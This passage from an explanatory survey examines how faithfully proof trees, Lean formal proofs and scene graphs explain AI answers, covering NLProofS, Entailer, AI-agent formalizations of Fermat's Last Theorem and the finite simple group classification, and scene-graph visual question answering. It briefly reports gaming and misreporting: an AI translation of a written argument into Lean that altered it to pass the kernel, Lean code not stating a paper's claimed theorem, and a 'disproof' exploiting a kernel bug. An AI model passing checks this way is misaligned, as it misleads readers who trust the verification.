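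One question is when the next new moon will occur. In the tree below, each sentence follows from those indented beneath it. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) quotes the answer and the lower step, but the fact about June 2 is a reconstruction.

```
The next new moon will occur on June 30.
  |-- The last new moon was on June 2.
  |-- The next new moon will occur 28 days after the last new moon.
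        |-- A new moon is a kind of phase of the moon.
        |-- A moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurs.
```

The students accepted a step if its conclusion was one that "a person would typically infer", which is a looser standard than logic. From "Planting trees increases the amount of trees in an environment" and "Tree roots reduce soil erosion", most people would infer that planting trees reduces erosion, but a logic program would reject the step because neither premise states that more trees means more roots.

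In the usual test, a system receives the facts and the correct answer and has to show why the answer is right. The tree it produces can't explain why a model chose June 30, because the system was given that date.

### A prover, a verifier and a search

A model that knows where its proof must end can work backwards from the answer. EntailmentWriter, which writes the whole tree at once, combined the two facts about moon phases into "The next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2", although neither fact mentions June. Yang and colleagues argue that hiding the statement from the step-writer, as ProofWriter and FaiRR do, works less well in ordinary language, where so many valid conclusions are available that most of them lead nowhere. Their system, NLProofS, shows the statement to the step-writer and adds a separate check:

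1. The prover, a language model trained on steps from the students' trees, writes a first proof.
2. A program takes part of that proof, and the prover proposes several possible next steps.
3. The verifier, another trained network, reads only the premises and conclusion of each step and rates its validity from 0 to 1. It learned from the students' steps and from invalid steps that a program generated.
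4. The program adds the proposed steps to a graph. If two steps lead to the same conclusion, it keeps the one that gives the conclusion the higher score.
5. The search repeats until no proposal improves the graph, and the program then extracts the best proof of the statement.

The scores follow two rules:

step score = (prover's score + verifier's score) / 2

score of a conclusion = the lowest of its step score and its premises' scores

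The given facts all score 1. With invented ratings, the moon example might look like this:

| Step | Prover | Verifier | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon facts → "28 days after the last new moon" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| That conclusion and the June 2 fact → "June 30" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moon facts → "28 days after June 2" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The sound proof uses the first two steps and scores 0.80, the lower of the two step scores. Any proof that includes the faulty third step scores at most 0.60, so the search rejects it, even though the prover ranked that step highest. If the verifier had mistakenly rated the faulty step 0.80, its step score would have been 0.85, and the search could have chosen the faulty proof.

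A proof's score also does not reflect its length. A proof with ten steps that each score 0.80 also scores 0.80. If each step independently had a 0.80 chance of being valid, all ten would be valid only 11 per cent of the time.

### What the verifier adds

Yang and colleagues tested NLProofS on 340 EntailmentBank questions, with irrelevant sentences mixed in with the facts, and on rule-based questions of the kind used for ProofWriter. These are the percentages of fully correct EntailmentBank proofs and of correct answers to the rule-based questions:

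| | EntailmentBank, proofs | Rule-based, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3 | 99.3 |
| Prover alone, no search | 31.8 | 64.3 |
| Search using only the prover's scores | 31.9 | 67.0 |
| Search using only the verifier's scores | 29.7 | 99.3 |

On EntailmentBank, the full system scores 1.5 points higher than the prover alone, a gain of about five questions, which is no larger than the typical variation between training runs. The larger gain that Yang and colleagues highlight, from 27.7 to 33.3 per cent, is over METGEN. All these figures probably understate how many proofs were sound, because a proof counts as correct only if it matches the students' tree, and a question can have several valid trees.

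The verifier matters far more on the rule-based questions, where the proof scores determine the answer. The prover was trained only on valid steps, so it also gave high scores to bad proofs. NLProofS tries to prove both the statement and its negation, formed by putting "I don't think" in front, and a simple classifier compares the two scores. The classifier receives only these scores, so a faulty proof with the same score as a valid one would produce the same answer.

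To find out what limited the system on EntailmentBank, Yang and colleagues added the students' own steps to the prover's proposals. This raised the share of correct proofs by 29.2 percentage points, so the main problem was that the prover often failed to propose the right step. Also giving the students' steps the top verifier score added 8.9 points more. The trained verifier had therefore been ranking other steps above the students' steps, though some of those other steps may also have been valid. GPT-5.5's close agreement with logic solvers suggests that newer models judge steps better, but a learned judgement can still be wrong.

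### Proofs built from the model's own beliefs

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) chooses the answer with the best-supported proof tree. It works backwards from each possible answer, generating premises that would imply it. It then uses the same model to judge whether each premise is true and whether the answer follows from the premises. It can support a premise with further premises in the same way.

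Suppose the question is whether a magnet will pick up an iron nail or a copper coin. For the nail, Entailer might generate the premises "The nail is made of iron" and "Magnets attract iron", and the model would rate both as true. For the coin, it would need the premise "Magnets attract copper", which the model should rate as false. If the model rated it as true, it could choose the coin, but a person reading the proof could see which error to correct.

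Tafjord and colleagues call these proofs "faithful" because the answer follows from the reasoning. The answer does depend on the proofs if their scores alone determine the choice. But the model's "yes" to a premise may result from a bias towards the answer that the premise supports, and the proof wouldn't show this. Accuracy was about the same with and without proofs, so it doesn't show whether the answers depend on them. A more direct test would change one of the model's replies from "yes" to "no" and see whether the system chose a different answer. Tafjord and colleagues also report that users judged more than 70 per cent of the proofs to show clearly how the answer followed from the facts, which measures plausibility.

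### How Lean checks a step

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing formal proofs. Its community library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use.

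The wire example from the first section makes a very short Lean proof:

```
theorem wire_conducts (Metal Conducts : Prop)
    (fact : Metal) (rule : Metal → Conducts) : Conducts :=
  rule fact
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They assume a proof that the wire is metal and a rule that turns any such proof into a proof that the wire conducts. The last line proves the theorem by applying the rule to the fact that the wire is metal. Lean checks that the rule accepts this kind of input and that its output matches the stated conclusion. If the fact were about some other property, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

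A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check. People, conventional programs and language models can all write Lean code, but the code counts as a proof only if the kernel accepts it. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof without scoring it, and a long proof is as secure as a short one if every step is valid.

### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on the language model Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean. Anthropic, Claude's developer, published it in September. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

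Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger proof. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents in translating the theorem's proof into Lean.

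| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 129 pages | About 15,000 pages |
| Time to write the Lean proof | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Size of the proof | 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 minor lemmas | 2.05 million declarations |

The Fermat agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Strictly, it is a graph, because one theorem can support several others. Each node holds a statement and, once an agent has proved it, a proof. Links show which theorems a proof uses, and no theorem can depend on itself, even indirectly. In greatly simplified form, the top of the graph is:

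```
Suppose Fermat's equation has a solution.
  --> The solution defines a special curve, the Frey curve.
        |-- Mazur's theorem: the curve has a property called irreducibility.
        |-- Wiles and Taylor: the curve is "modular".
              --> Ribet's theorem: a certain "level 2" object exists.
                    --> No such object exists, so there is no solution.
```

Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next and to work in parallel. Before trying to prove a statement, they usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false statements early.

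*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents a map of Axiom's proof with 100 milestones. One view shows the blueprint the agents received at the start, and another shows the finished code. Only the links in the finished code show what the checked proof uses.

### Errors in the published arguments

Translating the classification into Lean exposed mistakes in the published mathematics. Most were minor, such as typos, errors in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy differences from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps establish that the list of simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true,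 and Axiom's team proved it another way.

The dependency graph shows why this repair didn't affect later theorems. They use the statement of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, not its proof, so one valid proof can replace another. If the statement had been false, every theorem that depended on it would have needed a proof that didn't use it.

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with the papers behind it. The agents found no established errors in either, but many intermediate results differed. Some of the Lean results apply only to Frey curves, while the papers prove something more general. The Lean definition of a "modular" curve requires certain lists of numbers to match, while the main source paper defines the term geometrically, and Asher found no Lean proof connecting the two. A familiar name in the graph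 may therefore refer to a narrower result than the one mathematicians know. These differences don't weaken the final theorem, whose statement involves only whole numbers.

### A proof that doesn't record how the model found it

Once Lean's kernel accepts a proof of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem is equally well established whether the model understood the argument or tried variations until one passed. Readers don't have to trust Claude the way they would if it had only written a convincing argument in English.

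A dependency graph can pass a removal test without being faithful to the model, because a proof can justify an answer without explaining why the model gives it. If someone deletes a lemma, Lean rejects every theorem that relies on it, so the lemma is necessary to that proof. But Claude could almost certainly have said that Fermat's Last Theorem is true before the project began, because Wiles's proof is famous. That answer would have come from parametric knowledge, and deleting lemmas from the Lean code wouldn't change it.

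Excerpts from Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic published separately, also show the gap, because they include a dead end that a finished Lean proof need not include. On the third day, one agent planned to use a claim about the coefficients of certain functions, but abandoned that route after another agent pointed out that the claim was false.

On the sixth day, about five hours after the agents had proved the irreducibility result, a human reviewer's remark led Claude to work out which of Mazur's arguments the proof followed. Although Claude had written the proof, it had to reconstruct the strategy by rereading the finished statements. It concluded that the proof used Mazur's 1977 argument, not the 1978 one that it believed people usually cite.

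Claude chose most of these excerpts, and Anthropic hasn't independently verified their mathematical claims. The excerpts are chain of thought, so Lean's check doesn't establish whether they are faithful.

### What the kernel can't check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended, a problem that also affects database queries. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

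```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. Anthropic's version requires a, b and c to be positive, and a program confirmed that this version matches the statement in Mathlib.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem correctly but added the condition that c is no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would always be greater than cⁿ, and a proof would take a few lines. Lean would accept that proof, even though it would not prove the original theorem.

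Anyone who knows Lean can read the Fermat statement in a minute. The classification is much harder to check, because its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully, and it calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof could exist. But if a definition accidentally admitted extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

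Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't contain its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

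The kernel can also contain bugs. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. It exploited a missing check in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers released a fix within days.

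Such bugs are easier to guard against than misstatements, because a second checker can test the same proof. The Fermat proof passed two external checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean, one of which has a proof that its checking rules can't lead to a contradiction. This guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software running the kernel works correctly. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians used the kernel with the consistency proof to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

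Checking a Lean proof with more kernels cannot establish that a written explanation matches the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument to produce code the kernel accepts, so the code can be valid even if the written argument has a gap. Most readers will learn why the theorem holds from the written version, which the kernel never checked.

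## Questions about images answered on a scene graph

A program can answer a question about an image by running on its scene graph, much as a query runs on a database. To find the colour of the cup left of a laptop, the program locates the laptop, finds the objects linked to it by "left of", keeps the cup and looks up its colour. A reader can follow each step from the graph to the answer. But a neural network usually has to identify the objects and relations in the photograph first, and the program's steps don't explain how it did so.

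### Attention passed from node to node

Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, describe a system called XNM that works this way. A language network translates the question into a short program, which in this case has four instructions:

```
find "laptop" --> move to objects on its left --> keep "cup" --> read colour
```

XNM gives every object an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the first three instructions set or change these weights. The first compares each object with the word "laptop". For the second, XNM rates how well each edge matches "left" and passes the attention along the edges:

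new weight of an object = sum over the other objects of (their weight × weight of the edge from them)

If any result is above 1, XNM divides all the results by the largest one. The third instruction scores how well each object matches "cup" and keeps the smaller of that score and the object's current weight.

Suppose a white cup and a black lamp stand to the left of the laptop, and a red cup stands to the right. With invented numbers, the steps are:

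| | Laptop | White cup | Red cup | Black lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention after finding "laptop" | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of the edge from the laptop | – | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Attention after moving left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Match with "cup" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Attention after keeping "cup" | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For the last instruction, XNM averages the objects' colour vectors, weighted by attention:

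colour = (0.81 × white + 0.09 × red + 0.10 × black) / (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.10)

The result is 81 per cent white, and a small network turns it into the answer "white".

If an evaluator deletes the white cup, only the attention weights 0.09 and 0.10 remain. Dividing each by their sum, 0.19, gives a mixture of 47 per cent red and 53 per cent black, so XNM would probably answer "black", the colour of the lamp. A database query would return nothing. The change in XNM's answer shows that the white cup was necessary evidence, but a reader can tell only from the low total attention that the graph no longer contains a suitable cup.

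### Perfect graphs and detected graphs

Shi and colleagues tested XNM on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The data include every object's position and properties, so XNM can run on a perfect graph. They also tested it on detected graphs, in which the nodes hold image features instead of names. A variant of CLEVR tests new combinations of shape and colour. In its training pictures, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, while the test pictures swap the two sets of colours. The percentages of correct answers were:

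| | CLEVR | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect graph, correct program | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect graph, predicted program | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Detected graph, correct program | 97.9 | 72.2 |
| Detected graph, predicted program | 97.8 | 72.1 |

The instructions therefore worked perfectly, and translating the question barely reduced accuracy. On ordinary CLEVR pictures, the remaining errors came from inaccurate positions, hidden objects, and neighbouring objects that the detector merged or split. For example, XNM answered "no" when asked whether there were any red rubber cylinders, because one was hidden behind a large brown cylinder. The visible steps make such a mistake easy to locate.

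The failures on swapped colours are harder to see from the steps. Shi and colleagues found that XNM often told cubes from cylinders by their colour, so it didn't recognise a purple cube as a cube. On the ordinary pictures, relying on colour would give correct answers, and a reader would see attention move to the cubes after the instruction "find cube". The reader couldn't tell that XNM had used colour, because the attention weights show which objects it selected but not which of their features it used.

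On VQAv2.0, a set of questions about real photographs, XNM answered 67.5 per cent correctly. This dataset has no hand-made graphs or programs, so nobody can use the perfect-graph comparison to work out how many errors come from the detector. The task is also much harder, with 3,000 possible answers instead of 28. A well-known model that used the detected objects without a graph scored 66.3 per cent, so the graph added little.

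XNM's explanations are weaker on this dataset too. Shi and colleagues added a vector for the whole question just before the answer, so information can bypass the graph, as it did in the ConceptNet systems. Each step also mixes several instructions instead of using one. For one question, about what a man was wearing on his head, XNM went directly to the head and made almost no use of the instruction that follows relations. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the questions.

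### Keeping the detector's doubts in the graph

*Learning by Abstraction* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) presents the Neural State Machine, which also moves attention through a scene graph, but its graph records the detector's uncertainty. If the detector gives an object a 70 per cent chance of being a cup and a 30 per cent chance of being a bowl, the graph stores the object's identity as 0.7 × cup + 0.3 × bowl. It stores colours, materials and relations the same way, so the model can still answer correctly when the detector's first guess is wrong.

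A language network turns the question into a series of instructions, and the attention, which always adds up to 1, shifts over eight steps:

new attention = r × (attention arriving through relations) + (1 − r) × (attention based on the object's own properties)

The value r measures how much the instruction concerns a relation. For "left of", r might be 0.9. If the white cup would receive attention of 0.6 through relations and 0.2 for its own properties, its new attention is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

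Hudson and Manning tested the system on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. It answered 63.2 per cent correctly, compared with 41.1 per cent for a baseline that received only the question. They also trained reduced versions and compared them with the full system on a smaller test set, where the full system scored 63.0 per cent. A version that could not move its attention scored 55.4 per cent. A version that could move its attention, but had no information about which objects were related or how, scored 58.8 per cent.

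The relations and the movement of attention both helped on average. But the network that produces the final answer receives both the question and the attended objects, and the baseline shows how often a model can answer correctly from the question alone. If the system highlights a laptop, then a white cup, and answers "white", the highlighted objects may have determined the answer or only confirmed one that was already likely given the question. Moving the final attention to the red cup and rerunning the last network would distinguish these cases.

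### An agent that walks through the picture

*Scene Graph Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Hildebrandt, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses an agent that walks through the scene graph to reach an answer, as MINERVA does in medical graphs. The graph has nodes for colours and sizes as well as objects, and the agent starts at an added hub that links to every node.

One question was "What is the name of the appliance that is not small?" The agent took this path:

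```
hub --> large --size of--> refrigerator
```

The last node in the path is the answer, so the agent can't answer "refrigerator" unless the graph contains a refrigerator node. The path leaves out part of the reason for the answer, because it doesn't show that the refrigerator is an appliance. If the picture also contained a large table, the path wouldn't show why the agent didn't choose it.

Yes-or-no questions depend less on the path. For these, the agent returns to the hub partway through and finally moves to an added "yes" or "no" node. Another question was whether the pepper and the vegetable to the right of the ice cube were both green:

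```
hub --> green --colour of--> pepper        (back to the hub)
hub --> green --colour of--> vegetable --> yes
```

The ice cube isn't in the path, so a reader can't tell whether the agent found the right vegetable. It may have, because a graph neural network processes the scene graph first, and the vegetable's vector could include its position. The agent can also move to either "yes" or "no" after any path, so a neural network makes the final decision.

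With hand-made graphs from GQA, the agent answered 90.6 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 89.3 per cent that people scored from the pictures. With generated graphs, Hildebrandt and colleagues report 53.2 per cent on open questions, even though they counted only those whose answer was in the graph.

In *Graphhopper*, Koner, Li and colleagues (2021) developed the agent further and reported that it beat the Neural State Machine on both hand-made and generated graphs. For the generated graphs, they used a reduced version of GQA because the full set has so many kinds of objects and relations.

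### What detectors get wrong

Scores with hand-made graphs are a poor guide to how well these systems would handle a new photograph. A program generated GQA's questions from the same hand-made graphs, so those graphs nearly always contain the information needed to answer them. People wrote the questions in Visual Genome, the collection of annotated photographs that GQA's graphs come from. *An Empirical Study on Leveraging Scene Graphs for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang and Chao, 2019) cites an earlier finding that only 40 per cent of those questions had an answer that exactly matched names in the hand-made graph.

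Damodaran, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering*, compared the two kinds of graph on GQA. They used a graph neural network to encode the graph and an attention-based network to answer from it. They also removed the names of the relations, or the objects' attributes:

| | Hand-made graphs (%) | Generated graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|
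| Complete graph | 94.5 | 52.9 |
| No relation names | 85.1 | 53.2 |
| No attributes | 85.1 | 53.0 |

The relations and attributes each mattered for about one question in ten with hand-made graphs, but removing either from generated graphs made no difference to accuracy. Individual answers may still have changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even so, this evidence makes a relation from a generated graph a doubtful explanation for an answer.

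Damodaran and colleagues examined the graphs to find out why. A hand-made graph has 16 objects on average, and the generated graph lacks about 3 of them, so questions about whether an object is present were fairly unlikely to be answered wrongly. The generated graphs included most of the correct attributes but added many false ones, such as "blue" and "brown" for a grey phone. The relations were worst, and the two graphs of a typical picture shared only one or two edges. In the training data, "to the left of" and "to the right of" are each at least 18 times as frequent as the next most common relation, and the detector predicted them far too often.

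Part of the problem is that generated graphs differ from the hand-made ones the model was trained on. Before filtering, a generated graph lists 80 objects with ten attributes each. Damodaran and colleagues tested the model on hand-made graphs after randomly swapping or blanking out parts of them. Accuracy fell steadily, from 86.1 per cent at the lowest level of corruption (0.2) to 66.2 per cent at the highest (0.8), which is good evidence that the answers depended on the graph. The same model scored only 46.1 per cent on generated graphs.

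On another set of GQA questions, training on generated graphs raised accuracy from 37.3 to 46.8 per cent. Gradually replacing hand-made parts of the graphs with generated ones during training gave 47.8 per cent. *SelfGraphVQA* (2023) also starts from generated graphs, and trains on altered copies of them so that the model relies less on accidental patterns in the annotated data.

But UNITER, a forerunner of today's large vision-language models, scored 59.8 per cent on those questions directly from image features. Combining it with the graph-based model gave 59.2 per cent, so adding the graph did not help.

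Zhang and Chao's results are more favourable to generated graphs. They used Visual Genome questions with seven answer options and gave a graph neural network different combinations of inputs:

| | Without the image (%) | With the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| Generated graph, object names | 57.9 | 60.5 |
| Hand-made graph, object names | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Hand-made graph, names and attributes | 62.2 | 62.6 |

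Answers based on a generated graph alone were almost as good as answers based on the image alone, and using both improved on the image alone by only 2.2 points. Generated graphs gave better results than hand-made ones on counting questions, probably because human annotators leave out small objects.

The relations contributed little here as well. In a closely related version of the model, removing every edge from the hand-made graphs lowered accuracy from 62.5 to 61.3 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the list of objects. The generated relations were also incomplete. The detector's 100 highest-ranked triples for a picture included 30.6 per cent of the triples people had annotated.

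### An explanation assembled after the answer

In all these systems the graph is available before the answer. Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering Using Scene Graphs*, instead use it afterwards. Their answering model receives only the image and the question. As it works, it produces an attention map, a 7-by-7 grid of weights over the picture. A second program then looks for labels in the picture's hand-made scene graph that fit the map and the answer. Each label describes a rectangular region, and the program ranks the labels by this score:

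score = attention in the region × fit with the question and answer × √(length of the label) / log(area of the region)

A language model rates the fit. The last two factors favour longer descriptions and smaller regions. For the question "What is this game?" and the answer "Tennis", two of the highest-ranked explanations were "The picture shows: a tennis player hitting a ball." and "a blue and white tennis shoe".

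The answering model never received these labels, so deleting the whole graph wouldn't change its answer. The attention map is the only link between the explanation and the answer, and a map that covers the player doesn't show whether the model recognised a player, a racket or the green of the court. The language model weakens this link further because it favours phrases that suit the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

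Four members of the research group rated nearly 2,000 explanations for about 220 questions, without knowing which method produced each explanation. Explanations that used the attention map scored higher than those without it on 52 per cent of the questions and lower on 28 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the map ties the explanation to how the model reached its answer. But the raters judged relevance, so the result shows that the map made the explanations more plausible. Covering the highlighted region and asking the question again would test whether the answer depended on that region.

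The labels may still be useful for checking an answer. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who wants to know whether an answer is right. If the labels are accurate, a list such as "sofa along the wall, pillows on sofa" supports the answer "living room", however the model reached it.

### Answering from a few selected nodes

The system in Tilli and Vu's *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024) selects its explanation before it answers. It scores every node by how well the node matches the question, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring nodes, masks the rest, and predicts the answer from what remains. The selected nodes serve as the explanation. Because masking is part of training, the network's training inputs include small graphs, and the problem that Hase and colleagues described with removed words is much less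 serious.

The difficulty is in training the selection. A node is either in or out, and a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing, so the ordinary method of adjusting weights gets no signal. One solution, called IMLE, compares two selections. Suppose the system may keep two nodes, and these are the invented scores:

| | Cup | Laptop | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
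| Selected? | yes | no | yes |
| Score after a shift that would reduce the error | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Selected? | yes | yes | no |

The two selections differ in the laptop and the lamp, so training raises the laptop's score and lowers the lamp's. The real method also adds random noise. The size of the shift matters a lot, and a variant called AIMLE adjusts it automatically. Another method, SIMPLE, instead estimates how each score affects every node's chance of being selected.

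Tilli and Vu compared these methods on GQA, using only hand-made graphs. They also measured how often the words of the answer and the question appeared among the selected nodes. The averages over different training settings, in per cent, were:

| | Correct answers | Answer words selected | Question words selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 92.1 | – | – |
| AIMLE | 93.3 | 92.7 | 80.9 |
| SIMPLE | 91.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
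| IMLE | 81.1 | 65.2 | 72.9 |

Selecting nodes with AIMLE did not reduce accuracy, so a small part of the graph was sufficient evidence for most answers. The selected nodes may not all have been necessary, though, because the number of nodes is the same for every question, as Tilli and Vu acknowledge, and a simple question may need fewer. The word counts don't show which nodes were unnecessary, because "laptop" counts as a match whether or not the network used it.

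In a further test, 60 people each compared 18 pairs of explanations. AIMLE won 226 of its comparisons, lost 155 and tied 339. Using a statistical model, Tilli and Vu ranked AIMLE first, SIMPLE second and IMLE third, the same order as both word counts, and they conclude that the counts reflect human preferences well. But three methods have only six possible orders, so a random order would match one time in six. The order of SIMPLE and IMLE is also uncertain. SIMPLE won 200 comparisons and lost 263, while IMLE won 181 and lost 189, so IMLE did better by wins minus losses.

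These preferences measure plausibility. Since the system already masks nodes, it would be easy to test whether the selected nodes are necessary for the answer by masking them one at a time, then in pairs, and recording which answers change. Repeating this on generated graphs would show how often an answer depends on an object or relation that isn't in the picture.

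## Vision-language models trained to reason from a scene graph

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. One network turns the picture into vectors, and the language model processes these together with the question, then writes the reasoning and the answer. Unlike a program whose only input is a scene graph, a vision-language model doesn't need a graph. Developers can put one in the prompt as text or use one to create training examples. Either way, the model can still answer directly from the picture, even if its written reasoning refers to the graph.

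### Training on true and false scene graphs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, use scene graphs to teach a model which reasoning to prefer:

1. GPT-4o receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and lists the relevant objects, attributes and relations.
2. The model being trained writes a chain of thought from the image, the graph, the question and the correct answer.
3. A program finds the part of the graph that this chain mentions and alters it. It reverses a relation, replaces a key element with another from the scene, deletes a key element, or adds an irrelevant one.
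4. The model writes a new chain from each altered graph, this time without the image or the answer.
5. The program discards graphs that are too similar to the original or too different from it, and keeps three varied chains.
6. Training makes the original chain more probable relative to the altered ones.

One photograph shows a man crouching beside a motorcycle with a piece of paper, and the question is what he is probably doing. The chain from the true graph notes that he is next to the motorcycle, not on it, and that the paper may be a manual. It concludes that he is inspecting or repairing the motorcycle. With "man" deleted from the graph, the chain notes only that a motorcycle is standing on paved ground, which is suitable for riding, and concludes that he is riding it. These are the conclusions from all five graphs:

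| Change to the graph | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | Inspecting or repairing the motorcycle |
| "Man" deleted | Riding the motorcycle |
| "Paper" replaced by "window" | Examining a window |
| "Man looks at motorcycle" reversed | Sitting and reading the paper |
| "Building behind motorcycle" added | Inspecting the motorcycle |

The last chain is correct, and the added relation is true, but training still treats the chain as worse because that relation is irrelevant. The preferred chain also mentions several people around the motorcycle, which can't have come from the graph because it lists only one man.

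The training objective is called direct preference optimisation. For each chain, it measures how far training has changed the chain's log probability:

change = log probability now − log probability in the original model

loss = −log σ(β × [change for the true chain − change for the false chain])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start of training, both changes are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the true chain's log probability by 2 and lowers the false chain's by 3, σ(0.1 × 5) is 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47.

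The objective compares two whole texts that differ in more than the graph. The model was given the image and the correct answer when it wrote one text, and neither when it wrote the other. It could therefore reduce the loss partly by favouring chains with correct conclusions, without learning to check relations against the image.

### Where SceneAlign's gains come from

Wang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion weights and tested them on seven benchmarks. For comparison, they also trained each model only to imitate the true chains. These are the scores, in per cent, for two of the models:

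| | 3B, before | 3B, true chains only | 3B, SceneAlign | 7B, before | 7B, true chains only | 7B, SceneAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 45.0 |
| EMMA | 20.0 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| ScienceQA | 83.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| MMMU | 47.1 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| HallusionBench | 34.3 | 53.3 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
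| GQA | 69.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| SEED-Bench | 70.9 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 76.5 |

The largest gain is on HallusionBench, which tests whether models describe things that aren't in the picture. But imitating the true chains produced more than half of that gain for all five models, and 19 of the 24 points for the smallest. HallusionBench questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 34 per cent is worse than guessing, and some of the improvement may come from learning to give an answer in the expected form. No model's score on GQA changed by more than 0.6 points, though training on graphs might be expected to help most there because GQA's questions come from scene graphs.

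The choice of false chains affected the results. When they were chosen at random, the 7-billion-weight model scored 58.2 per cent on HallusionBench, less than it scored after imitating true chains alone. Leaving out any one of the four alterations lowered the smaller model's HallusionBench score by about 1 point or less. On EMMA, leaving out deletions made no difference, but leaving out one of the others lowered the score by up to 4 points. When the program altered only one kind of element, altering relations gave the best HallusionBench score, though only by about a point.

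Wang and colleagues conclude that SceneAlign makes reasoning more faithful, but these benchmarks score final answers, so the results don't show whether the trained models' answers depend on their reasoning chains.

### Rewards for naming the right objects

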